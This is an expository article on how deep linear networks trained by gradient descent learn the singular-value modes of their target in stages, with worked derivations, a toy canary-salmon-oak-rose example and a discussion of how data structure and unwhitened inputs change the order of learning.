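# How deep linear networks learn in stages, and the order in which networks acquire structure

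## Deep linear networks and the question of learning order

A deep linear network is a neural network that only multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. Ordinary neural networks also multiply their inputs by matrices of adjustable numbers, called weights, but between multiplications they apply a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. This extra step lets them compute functions that no single matrix can. Without it, the chain of matrices is equivalent to a single matrix, because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, noted that linear units were often considered uninteresting for this reason.

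Training such a network is much more complicated than the function it computes. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. Starting from small random weights, a deep linear network typically barely improves for a long time, then its error drops suddenly, levels off, and drops again. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, noted that simulations of nonlinear networks had produced curves of this shape for years without a quantitative explanation. For linear networks, an explanation can be derived by hand. During each drop, the network learns one or more components of the pattern in the data, and it usually learns the strongest component first.

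### The loss and the target map

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, each pairing an input vector $x_i$ with a desired output vector $y_i$. A network with $L$ layers of weights outputs $W_L \cdots W_1 x$. Write $M$ for the product $W_L \cdots W_1$. The squared loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| M x_i - y_i \|^2 .$$

Only two summaries of the data affect how this quantity changes with the weights. One is $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction and how far they are correlated (taking their mean to be zero). The other is $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, which records how outputs go together with inputs. Expanding the square gives

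$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}(M \Sigma M^\top) - \mathrm{Tr}(M C^\top) + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \|y_i\|^2 .$$

Most of the theory assumes whitened inputs: someone has rescaled the data beforehand so that every input direction has equal variance and no two are correlated. Then $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, which requires at least as many examples as input dimensions. The first two terms now complete to a square, and the loss becomes

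$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \| M - C \|_F^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The constant, as Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, point out, is the part of the loss that no linear map of the inputs can fit. So the best possible matrix is $C$ itself. Call it the target map, $T$. (With inputs that nobody has whitened, the best matrix is the ordinary least-squares solution $C\Sigma^{-1}$, provided $\Sigma$ has an inverse.)

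Training a deep linear network on whitened data therefore moves a product of matrices towards a fixed matrix $T$, and the loss is half the squared distance between the product and $T$, plus a constant. The loss measures only how well the network fits the training examples. Working out how well the network will do on new examples requires further assumptions about where the data come from.

### Splitting the target into modes

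"The strongest component" of a matrix has an exact meaning, which comes from the singular value decomposition. Any matrix $T$ is a sum

$$T = \sum_k s_k \, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

in which the vectors $v_k$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the vectors $u_k$. Each term is a mode. It has an input direction $v_k$, an output direction $u_k$ and a strength $s_k$, the singular value. An input that points along $v_k$ comes out pointing along $u_k$, stretched by the factor $s_k$.

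Take

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends the input $(1,1)$ to $(3,3)$, three times as long and in the same direction. It sends $(1,-1)$ to $(-1,1)$, which has the same length and points the opposite way. Those are the two modes. The strong one has strength 3, with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ as both input and output direction. The weak one has strength 1, and carries $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ to $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$. Added up, they return the matrix:

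$$T = 3 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \cdot \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A mode can correspond to something a person would recognise. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses a toy data set in which the input names a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose and the output lists that item's properties. One mode separates animals from plants. Its input direction is positive for the canary and the salmon and negative for the oak and the rose, and its output direction is positive for "can move".

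The decomposition also splits up the loss. If the network's matrix $M$ has the same directions as $T$ but strengths $m_k$ in place of $s_k$, then the loss above its constant is $\tfrac12\sum_k (s_k - m_k)^2$. In the example, a network that outputs zero for every input starts at $\tfrac12(9+1) = 5$. Learning only the strong mode lowers this to 0.5, while learning only the weak mode lowers it to 4.5. With a single layer of weights, gradient descent does not always learn the strong mode first, even though learning that mode reduces the loss more.

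### One layer has no stages

Making the steps of gradient descent very small turns it into a differential equation, called gradient flow, in which the weights change continuously at a rate equal to minus the gradient of the loss. For a network with one weight matrix, $M$ is the weight matrix, the gradient of $\tfrac12\|M-T\|_F^2$ is $M - T$, and the equation reads

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = T - M .$$

The gap $M - T$ shrinks at a rate equal to itself, so at time $t$ it is $e^{-t}$ times what it was at the start. Hence

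$$M(t) = e^{-t} M(0) + (1 - e^{-t})\, T .$$

The matrix moves in a straight line from its starting point to $T$. Each mode follows $m_k(t) = e^{-t} m_k(0) + (1-e^{-t}) s_k$, so the rate of learning does not depend on $s_k$. Starting from zero, the example network has learned 63% of each mode at $t = 1$ (strengths of 1.90 and 0.63) and 95% of each at $t = 3$. The loss above its constant is $5e^{-2t}$, which falls smoothly and is steepest at the start.

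The strong mode's gradient is three times as large here, but the mode also has three times as far to go, so the two effects cancel. The strong mode even takes slightly longer to come within a fixed error $\epsilon$ of its target. Saxe and colleagues give this time as proportional to $\ln(s_k/\epsilon)$, which for $\epsilon = 0.01$ means about 5.7 units of time for the strong mode and 4.6 for the weak one. They conclude that a shallow network learns essentially all its modes at the same time.

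This result depends on whitened inputs. On raw data the equation is $dM/dt = C - M\Sigma$, and the gap closes faster along input directions in which the data vary more. A single layer can then learn some things before others, though from a zero start each still follows an exponential with no initial plateau. Whitening removes that source of order, which makes it easier to isolate what depth adds.

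### What a second layer changes

Now let $M = W_2 W_1$. The network can still compute the same functions if the hidden layer between the two matrices is wide enough, but the product cannot have more modes than there are hidden units. With a single hidden unit, the example network can at best learn the strong mode alone, so its loss stays at least 0.5 above the constant. Fukumizu (1998), in *Effect of Batch Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, gives this restriction as a reason not to equate the two-matrix model with the usual linear one. He also notes the other difference, which is that the function is linear in the input but quadratic in the parameters.

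That second difference is what changes the training. Gradient flow now gives two coupled equations,

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top (T - W_2 W_1), \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = (T - W_2 W_1)\, W_1^\top .$$

The error $T - M$ still drives the learning, but each layer's equation multiplies it by the other layer's weights. When $W_2$ is small, $W_1$ hardly changes, however large the error is, and vice versa. Multiplying out the brackets gives terms with three weight matrices, so the equations are cubic in the weights, whereas the one-layer equation was linear. With more layers, the equation for each layer multiplies the error by the transposed product of all the layers above it and by the transposed product of all the layers below it, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) describe in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*.

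The smallest network of this kind has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies its input by a number $a$ and then by a number $b$, and if the target is 1 the loss, leaving out the factor of one half, is

$$E(a,b) = (1 - ab)^2 .$$

At $a = b = 0$ the loss is 1. Changing either weight alone doesn't change the loss, because the other is still zero and so is the product. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient flow started exactly there would never leave. But the point is not a minimum, because moving both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 0.980. Moving one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to 1.020. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction is called a saddle point, because the surface curves down one way and up the other, like a saddle.

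Small random weights start training close to the saddle, though not exactly at it. With $a = b = 0.01$, the slope along each weight is about 0.02 in size. A network with a single weight $m = ab = 0.0001$ and loss $(1-m)^2$ computes the same function, but its slope is about 2. The two-weight network therefore starts on a plateau that is a hundred times flatter. As its weights grow, the slope steepens until the loss drops. The full growth curve is derived in the next section. The plateau depends on the weights and not just on the function they compute. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.0001$, the product is still 0.0001, but the slope along $b$ is about 2 and learning starts at once.

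More layers flatten the saddle further. For $(1 - abc)^2$, moving all three weights from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.998. At the origin, all the second derivatives are zero, so the curvature there can't be used to find a direction that lowers the loss. Wendin and Altafini call such points non-strict saddles and warn that training can slow so much near them that someone might stop it too early.

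### How the subject developed

Early work on deep linear networks studied the shape of the loss surface, and work on the timing of learning came later. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that with one hidden layer the surface has a single minimum, up to different weights that give the same product, and that every other point with zero gradient is a saddle. They noted that gradient descent could in theory get stuck at a saddle, though simulations suggested this was unlikely, and they expected the main features of the surface to hold with several hidden layers. Kawaguchi proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) that in deeper linear networks every local minimum is global. Fukumizu had already solved the training equations of the network with one hidden layer in closed form in 1998, using a large-sample approximation and starting weights whose two layers match in size. He was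 studying overtraining, the rise in error on new data late in training, and did not discuss stages. Stages became a focus in 2013, when Saxe and colleagues found starting weights from which the modes evolve independently, solved each mode separately, and got long plateaus with rapid transitions between them. Their solutions also roughly matched simulations from small random weights and of one nonlinear network, though they thought the match probably depended on the problem. By the time of Wendin and Altafini's survey, it was established that networks whose weights start near zero learn the modes in order from the largest singular value to the smallest, and that networks whose weights start far from zero can learn all the modes together.

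### Three questions

A real target has many modes, each of which may have its own plateau, so which does a network learn first? A mode's strength may help determine the order, but the one-layer solution shows that strength alone is not enough, and real inputs are rarely whitened. We also need to know how long each plateau lasts, how that depends on depth and the initial size of the weights, and under what conditions the stages merge into a smooth curve.

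The last question is whether a network learns its target before it can reach it reliably. Martin and colleagues prove that in a two-layer network started from very small weights, the directions of the product of the weight matrices turn towards those of the target while the loss is still flat. The weights therefore contain information about the target before the outputs show it. Something similar may matter for systems that act over many steps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of language models into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which differs between runs. They ask which will dominate as models grow more capable and their tasks harder. A model whose bias fell well before its variance would have the right target but still often miss it on individual runs.

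## How one component of the target is learned

The coupled equations for the two layers are hard to solve from arbitrary starting weights. But from the special starting weights that Saxe and colleagues found in 2013, the equations separate into one small equation per mode, each with a solution that fits on one line.

### From matrices to single numbers

Write the target's singular value decomposition in matrix form, $T = U S V^\top$, with the output directions $u_k$ as the columns of $U$, the input directions $v_k$ as the columns of $V$ and the strengths $s_k$ on the diagonal of $S$. Now start the two layers at

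$$W_1 = R D V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U D R^\top ,$$

where $D$ is diagonal with small positive entries $d_k$, and the columns $r_k$ of $R$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other. The first layer takes the part of the input that lies along $v_k$, scales it by $d_k$ and sends it into the hidden layer along $r_k$. The second layer takes whatever arrives along $r_k$, scales it by $d_k$ again and sends it out along $u_k$. So each mode has a channel of its own through the hidden layer.

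These weights are aligned, because the directions of the product $W_2W_1 = U D^2 V^\top$ are already those of $T$. They are also balanced, which means that $W_2^\top W_2$ equals $W_1 W_1^\top$ (both are $R D^2 R^\top$ here). The error is $T - M = U(S - D^2)V^\top$, and putting it into the equation for the first layer gives

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top (T - M) = R D U^\top \, U (S - D^2) V^\top = R \, \big[ D(S - D^2) \big] \, V^\top .$$

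The right-hand side has the same form as $W_1$ itself: $R$, then a diagonal matrix, then $V^\top$. Gradient flow therefore changes only the diagonal entries and leaves the directions where they are. The second layer works out the same way, with the same diagonal matrix in the middle, so the two layers also stay balanced. What remains is one equation for each entry,

$$\frac{d\,d_k}{dt} = d_k\,(s_k - d_k^2).$$

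The learned strength of the mode is $m_k = d_k^2$, and by the chain rule it changes at $2d_k$ times this rate. Dropping the subscript,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s - m).$$

No other mode appears in the equation. It is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches a limit. Theorists still build on this equation. For example, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) assumes the same aligned and balanced weights and adds random noise to the training.

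### Slow, then fast, then slow

The factor $s - m$ is the remaining error, and a one-layer network has that factor too. The factor $m$ comes from depth. To see where it enters, call the mode's weight in the first layer $a$ and its weight in the second layer $b$, so that $m = ab$. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

While both weights are small they barely move, which causes the plateau described in the previous section. As $a$ grows it speeds up $b$, and vice versa. While $m$ is far below $s$, the equation is close to $dm/dt = 2sm$, so $m$ grows exponentially with a doubling time of $\ln 2/(2s)$. Because $m$ starts very small, it stays small for many doublings, and the loss hardly changes. Growth is fastest at $m = s/2$, where $m$ increases at a rate of $s^2/2$. After that the shrinking error slows growth, and as $m$ nears $s$ the remaining gap closes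 exponentially at rate $2s$.

To get the whole curve, collect the terms in $m$ on one side and integrate from the starting strength $m_0$:

$$t = \int_{m_0}^{m} \frac{dm'}{2m'(s-m')} = \frac{1}{2s} \ln \frac{m\,(s - m_0)}{m_0\,(s - m)} .$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st}}{e^{2st} - 1 + s/m_0} .$$

An easier way to hold on to this result is through the ratio $m/(s-m)$, the part of the mode that the network has learned divided by the part that it hasn't. This ratio grows by a factor of exactly $e^{2st}$, from the first moment to the last. The mode reaches half strength when the ratio equals 1, and that happens at

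$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/m_0 - 1)}{2s}.$$

As a mode grows from 10 to 90 per cent of its full strength, the ratio of its learned strength to its remaining strength rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This growth takes a time of $\ln(81)/(2s)$, or about $2.2/s$, regardless of the mode's initial strength.

Saxe and colleagues state that a mode starting at a small strength $\epsilon$ comes within $\epsilon$ of its target after a time of about $\frac{1}{s}\ln(s/\epsilon)$. The corresponding time for a single layer of weights was $\ln(s/\epsilon)$, so the second layer adds the factor $1/s$. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) likewise say in *Neural networks*, a review of the physics-based theory, that each mode has a learning time inversely related to its singular value. The logarithm is larger for stronger modes, which have further to grow, but it increases too slowly with $s$ to change the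 order in which modes are learned when they all start from the same small strength.

### Three modes in one network

Suppose the target has strengths 4, 2 and 1, and every mode starts at $m_0 = 0.001$. The formulas give these times for each mode, along with the loss (above its constant) that would remain if the network had fully learned only that mode and the stronger ones.

| Target strength | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | 10–90% width | Remaining loss |
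|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 0.55 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.45 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 | 0 |

Before training, the loss is about $\tfrac12(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5$. Learning each mode lowers the loss by $s^2/2$, which is 8 for the strongest mode, 2 for the next and 0.5 for the weakest.

The strongest mode has to double its ratio of learned to unlearned about 12 times to reach half strength, while the weakest has to do so only about 10 times. The strongest still gets there much sooner, because each doubling takes it 0.087 units of time, compared with 0.35 for the weakest. When the strongest mode is half learned, the middle one has reached 3 per cent of its target and the weakest 0.8 per cent.

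The values 2.5 and 0.5 are idealised. With this starting strength, the loss slows near each of them but doesn't level off. It is 10.3 at $t = 0.5$, 5.0 at $t = 1$, 1.9 at $t = 1.5$ and 0.8 at $t = 2$. The loss falls at a rate of about 19 in the steepest part of the first drop. The rate then eases to about 1.8 near $t = 1.4$ and rises again to about 2.4 as the middle mode is learned. Only the initial stretch is truly flat. Smaller starting weights would lengthen the wait before each mode is learned without lengthening the transitions, which would turn the slowdowns into plateaus.

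The loss falls throughout, but a single entry of the matrix may overshoot its target. The previous section's example matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 2 off it, has modes of strength 3 and 1. The strong mode alone is a matrix with 1.5 in every position, so the diagonal entries climb to nearly 1.5 and fall to 1 only when the network learns the weak mode. Saxe and colleagues found the same effect in 2018 in their toy data on animals and plants, where the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises for a while and then falls. They also proved that a one-layer network never does this. They compare these temporary errors with false beliefs that children sometimes hold for a time, such as that worms have bones.

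### What each assumption does

Setting up the aligned start for a general target requires computing the singular value decomposition of $T$, and anyone who has that decomposition has no need to train the network. So the mode equation is of practical interest only if networks with ordinary starting weights behave in nearly the same way, which depends on four assumptions.

**Whitened inputs** keep the error in the form $T - M$. With the raw-data error $C - M\Sigma$, the substitution above leaves $V^\top \Sigma V$ in the middle of the equation. This matrix is diagonal only if the inputs' components along the target's input directions are uncorrelated. Otherwise, progress on one mode changes the error that drives another, and the equations no longer separate.

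**Alignment** removes interference between modes. Without it, each mode $k$ has a whole vector of weights $a_k$ leading from its input direction to the hidden units, and another vector $b_k$ leading from the hidden units to its output direction. For this general case Saxe and colleagues derive

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = (s_k - a_k \cdot b_k)\, b_k \;-\; \sum_{j \neq k} (a_k \cdot b_j)\, b_j ,$$

with a matching equation for $b_k$. The first term is the one we have already met: the two vectors of a mode enlarge each other, and they also turn towards each other. The sum is new. The number $a_k \cdot b_j$ measures how much of an input along $v_k$ leaks out along $u_j$, where the target has nothing, and gradient descent works to remove the leak. They describe this as competition between modes that pushes the vectors of different modes towards right angles. From an aligned start all the leaks are zero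 and stay zero. From small random weights they are small but not zero, so the mode equation is then an approximation.

For some targets, the weights can start out aligned with the target without anyone first computing its directions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) considers symmetric targets of the form $V S V^\top$ and starts every weight matrix as a small multiple of the identity matrix. These weights are aligned with the target because the identity equals $VV^\top$ for any orthogonal $V$.

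**Balance** is what turns two unknowns, $a$ and $b$, into one. In general the product rule gives

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - m),$$

which reduces to $2m(s-m)$ only if $a = b$. How far the two weights differ is fixed at the start. The rate of change of $a^2$ is $2ab(s-ab)$ and so is that of $b^2$, which means that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry: multiplying $a$ by some number and dividing $b$ by the same number leaves the loss as it was. Suppose that both weights start below 0.03 or so. Their squares then differ by less than 0.001, and they still differ by less than 0.001 once the weights have grown to around 1, where such a gap is negligible. This is why small random weights count as roughly balanced. The lopsided start in the previous section, with $a = 1$ and $b$ near zero, had no plateau because $a^2 + b^2$ then stays at about 1 or more for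 the whole of training.

The signs of the weights matter too. If $a$ and $b$ start with equal size and opposite signs, their product is negative and both shrink towards zero, so the mode ends up at the saddle point and stays there. Random weights will practically never meet this condition exactly, but starting close to it delays learning. Starting from the identity can also leave a mode stuck at the saddle point. In the example matrix with strengths 3 and 1, the weak mode reverses its input, so the two layers need weights of opposite sign for that mode, but the identity gives them the same sign. Gradient flow from the identity therefore learns only the strong mode and gets stuck at a loss of 0.5.

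**Small steps** let a differential equation approximate gradient descent. With steps of size $\eta$, a balanced mode can settle at its target only if $\eta$ is below $1/s$. The strongest mode therefore sets the limit, which is 0.25 in the three-mode example, and steps must be well below that to follow the curve closely. When training updates the weights after every example, Saxe and colleagues require a learning rate far below $1/(s_1 P)$, where $P$ is the number of examples and $s_1$ the largest strength. The weights then barely change during one pass through the data, which justifies averaging over the examples. The separation into modes is less sensitive to step size than the timing is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* proves by induction that, with its identity initialization, each finite step of gradient descent leaves the singular vectors of every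 layer unchanged. Steps that are too large can make a mode overshoot or oscillate, but they don't mix it with the others.

### Simulations from random weights

Saxe and colleagues tested the formula in 2013 on networks that did not start aligned. Their training set had 32 items, each with 1,000 features and an input pattern at right angles to all the others. They generated each feature by tossing a coin at the top of a five-level binary tree and passing the value down, with a 10 per cent chance of flipping it along each branch, so neighbouring items ended up with similar features. The hidden layer had 32 units, the learning rate was 0.0005 and the formula's starting strength was one millionth.

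Dividing the formula's times by the learning rate of 1/2,000 converts them to passes through the data. A mode of strength 80 should reach half strength after about 230 passes, and a mode of strength 20 after about 840. The paper's plot covers strengths up to 80 and roughly 1,000 passes. For seven of the modes, it compares the formula with a linear network started from small random weights and with a nonlinear network that had one hidden layer and used tanh, which is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones.

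They judged the formula a reasonable but inexact approximation to both. Over 100 random starts, they measured how much later each mode reached half strength than the formula predicted. They attributed the delays to competition between modes and, in the nonlinear network, to the levelling-off of tanh. The axis for these delays in their plot ends at 60 per cent of the predicted time. An error that large could swap the order of two modes of similar strength, so the formula is a safer guide to the shape of the curves and the order of well-separated modes than to exact times.

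The result for the linear network is fairly strong evidence about the alignment and balance assumptions, because random weights satisfy neither exactly. It doesn't test the whitening assumption, because patterns at right angles to each other meet it by construction. In their 2018 paper, Saxe and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller hand-made set with 4 items, 7 features and 16 hidden units, starting from a strength of 0.0001, and again found that the formula described the linear network accurately. The set's four modes have strengths in the ratio 2.65 to 1.73 to 1 to 1. The two weakest are equal, so under the formula they rise together in a single stage.

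The result for the tanh network is harder to interpret. A nonlinear network doesn't compute a matrix, so it has no singular values to track. Saxe and colleagues instead correlated its outputs with the inputs at each point in training, and measured how much of that correlation lay along each of the target's modes. The curves therefore show the linear part of what the network had learned, in the directions where they expected to find it, and would leave out anything the network did in other directions or that a correlation can't detect.

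## How the structure of the data sets the order

The target strengths in the mode equation come from the training data, so to know what a deep linear network will learn first, we need to know which patterns in the data have large singular values. For data in which items fall into categories and subcategories, Saxe and colleagues worked this out in their 2018 paper on semantic development, published in *PNAS* in 2019.

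### Four items and seven features

Their toy data set with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose is small enough to solve by hand. The target map $T$ has a row for each feature and a column for each item, with a 1 wherever the item has the feature:

| Feature | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
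| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item's input is a vector with a 1 in that item's position and 0 elsewhere, so the canary's input is no closer to the salmon's than to the oak's. All the similarity is in the outputs. The inputs are whitened apart from a constant factor of 1/4, which comes from averaging over four examples and only slows learning. The times below omit this factor.

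To find the strengths, count the features that items share. Each item has three features, shares two of them with its partner (the other animal or the other plant) and shares one with each item of the other pair. These counts are the entries of $T^\top T$, and the eigenvalues of that matrix are the squares of the strengths. For each pattern across the items, add up one item's counts, with a minus sign for items on the opposite side:

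- all four items together: $3+2+1+1 = 7$
- animals against plants: $3+2-1-1 = 3$
- canary against salmon: $3-2 = 1$
- oak against rose: $3-2 = 1$

The strengths are therefore $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$, $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$, 1 and 1. If every mode starts at $m_0 = 0.001$, the half-time formula gives half-times of 1.49 for the mode common to all the items, 2.15 for animals against plants, and 3.45 for each of the other two. The two weakest modes rise together, so the network learns the four modes in three stages. With this time scale, the loss minus its constant term starts near 6, and the three stages lower it by 3.5, 1.5 and 1.

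### Why broad distinctions are usually stronger

The squared strengths are also the sums $7 = 4+2+1$, $3 = 2+1$ and $1$, where each term is the number of items that have a given kind of feature. A feature common to everything contributes 4, a feature shared by one pair contributes 2, and a feature of a single item contributes 1. The distinction between animals and plants depends on the features of single items as well as those of the pairs, since flying is evidence of being an animal, while the distinction between canary and salmon depends only on flying and swimming.

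Saxe and colleagues prove the general version for items at the ends of a regularly branching tree. Number the levels from 0 at the root downwards. Let $n_k$ be the number of items below one branch point at level $k$, and let $\Delta_k$ be the number of extra features that two items share because they have a common ancestor at level $k$ and not only at the level above. A distinction at level $l$ then has the squared strength

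$$s_l^2 = \sum_{k \ge l} n_k\,\Delta_k .$$

Every term is positive, and a finer distinction has fewer terms, so strength always falls down the tree. When every branch point has the same large number of branches, strength falls so steeply that the time the network needs to learn a level grows roughly exponentially with the level's depth.

The proof assumes that closer relatives always share more features and that no two items are opposites overall. Without the feature "grows", the squared strengths in the toy example become 3, 3, 1 and 1, so the first two stages merge. More generally, if an item has overlap $d$ with itself, $a$ with its partner and $b$ with each item of the other pair, the squared strengths are $d+a+2b$, $d+a-2b$ and $d-a$. Overlaps can be negative if features take the values +1 and −1. If $b$ is negative, the split into animals and plants is stronger than the mode common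 to all the items. If $a$ is negative and larger in size than $b$, the network learns the finest distinctions first.

Saxe and colleagues used such cases to address the finding from psychology that people learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", sooner than "animal" or "robin". They constructed patterns of similarity that would produce this order in a network, but didn't test whether the features of real birds and fish follow such a pattern.

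Real data also contain noise, and a category can be too weak to have a mode of its own. Suppose a category has $K_o$ items and $K_f$ features among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features in total. A member has each of the category's features with probability $p$, and all other features occur with probability $q$. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \cdot \frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}} .$$

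For large data sets, they show that when coherence is 1 or less, the directions the network learns have no overlap with the category. They call this threshold permissive. In their example, a category has 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features. If the first factor is 1, its coherence is 1.26, and they describe the category as easy to learn. But their formula for accuracy gives a correlation of only about 0.43 between the learned feature direction and the true one. The network would detect the category but would not clearly separate most of its features from the background.

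### Temporary false attributions

The order of learning causes particular errors during training. If each stage finished before the next began, the network would give the following answers for the salmon.

| Feature | After the first mode | After the second | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
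| Has bark | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

After learning the first mode, the network gives the same output for every item, the average of all four. After learning the second, it gives the average animal for both animals and the average plant for both plants. It now assigns the canary's own feature to the salmon at strength 0.5, although that feature was zero in every training example with a salmon. The first two modes each contribute 0.25 to this value and the canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, so learning that mode removes the error.

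Gradient descent makes this mistake because the mistake lowers the total error. Until the network can tell the two animals apart, it has to give both the same value for "flies", and the best single value is 0.5. Moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the squared error for the salmon from 0 to 0.25, but lowers it for the canary from 1 to 0.25.

In the actual solution the stages overlap, so the error is smaller. With $m_0 = 0.001$, the error peaks at 0.38 near $t = 2.6$, then falls to 0.25 at $t = 3.45$ and 0.05 at $t = 4.55$. Reducing $m_0$ to $10^{-6}$ separates the stages better and raises the peak to 0.48. A similar error occurs a stage earlier, when the network has learned what the items have in common but hardly anything about how animals differ from plants. Near $t = 1.8$, it predicts "moves" for the oak at a strength of about 0.31.

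Saxe and colleagues point out that an entry can rise and fall like this whenever different modes contribute to it with opposite signs, so such errors should be common even if the data never change. How long an error lasts depends on the gap between the strengths of the modes involved. If the animal–plant mode were no stronger than the canary–salmon mode, the two would rise together, and their contributions to the prediction that a salmon can fly would partly cancel from the start.

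This mechanism might explain children's false beliefs, but there is little human evidence for it. The claim that children think worms have bones comes from Susan Carey's 1985 book *Conceptual Change in Childhood*. Saxe and colleagues collected no new data from children and fitted no curve to children's answers. They also did not measure which features children encounter, which they would need to predict which false beliefs appear and when. A child might instead infer that worms have bones because worms are animals and animals have bones, and that belief would also disappear once the child learned more about worms.

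There is better controlled human evidence for the first stage, from an experiment in which the researchers controlled the data and so knew the average answer. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) trained people for three days on a category task with a hierarchical structure. They tracked how well people rejected labels that did not apply, and compared this with the score from ignoring the item and always giving the average answer. Early in training, people showed the pattern expected from the average answer, as networks did. We can't infer from this result whether people later pass through a stage like the one in which salmon are said to fly.

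### When the inputs are not whitened

In the toy example all inputs have the same size and stand at right angles. Pixels in photographs, for instance, vary together, and some combinations of them vary far more than others. The directions along which the components of the inputs are uncorrelated are called principal components. If the target's input directions $v_k$ happen to be principal components, the modes still evolve separately. Let $d$ be the variance of the inputs along $v_k$. The mode equation becomes

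$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2\,d\,m\,(s - m),$$

which is the old equation with a clock that runs $d$ times as fast. For a single layer of weights the equation is $dm/dt = d\,(s-m)$. So the variance alone sets the speed of a one-layer network, and the product $d\,s$ sets the speed of a two-layer network apart from the logarithm in the half-time.

That product is the singular value of the input–output correlation matrix $C$. If the variance of an input doubles while its relation to the output stays the same, that singular value doubles too, and the network learns the mode twice as fast. The literature often states the result in terms of $C$, which can mislead. For example, *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes input correlations as changing where a mode of a deep network ends up but not its rate of learning. This is right if the singular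 value of $C$ stays fixed as the input correlations change.

When inputs aren't whitened, a network doesn't always learn first the mode that lowers the loss most. Fully learning a mode with input variance $d$ and target strength $s$ lowers the loss by $\tfrac12 d s^2$, but the speed of learning is proportional to $d s$. Suppose one input direction has variance 10 and target strength 0.3, and another has variance 1 and target strength 2. Learning the first lowers the loss by 0.45, and learning the second lowers it by 2. But starting from $m_0 = 0.001$, a two-layer network has half learned the first at $t = 0.95$ and the second at $t = 1.90$. With whitened inputs and equal, very small starts, this can't happen, because the strongest mode is learned first and also lowers the loss most.

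A bias term, the adjustable constant that most networks add in each layer, has a similar effect. It acts as an extra input that is always 1, which gives all items something in common. In the toy data without the feature "grows", the mode common to all the items and the animal–plant mode tie, each with a half-time of 2.15. Adding a bias in the first layer multiplies the squared size of the inputs along their common direction by five. This reduces the common mode's half-time to 0.86 and leaves the animal–plant mode's unchanged, so the network now learns the average answer in a distinct first stage. Rubruck and colleagues prove that linear networks with such a bias learn this answer first when the data are symmetric enough for the constant pattern to be a mode of both inputs and outputs. They also found that correlated inputs can produce the same stage without any bias.

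All of these exact solutions need the target's input directions to coincide with principal components. For linearly independent inputs, Rubruck and colleagues give the equivalent condition that the matrix of similarities between the examples' inputs commutes with the matrix of similarities between their outputs. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, object that most data sets don't satisfy such an assumption, because it ties the structure of the raw inputs to the labels. Their analysis instead assumes very wide hidden layers and random starting weights of roughly the size practitioners use, which is much larger than in the theory so far.

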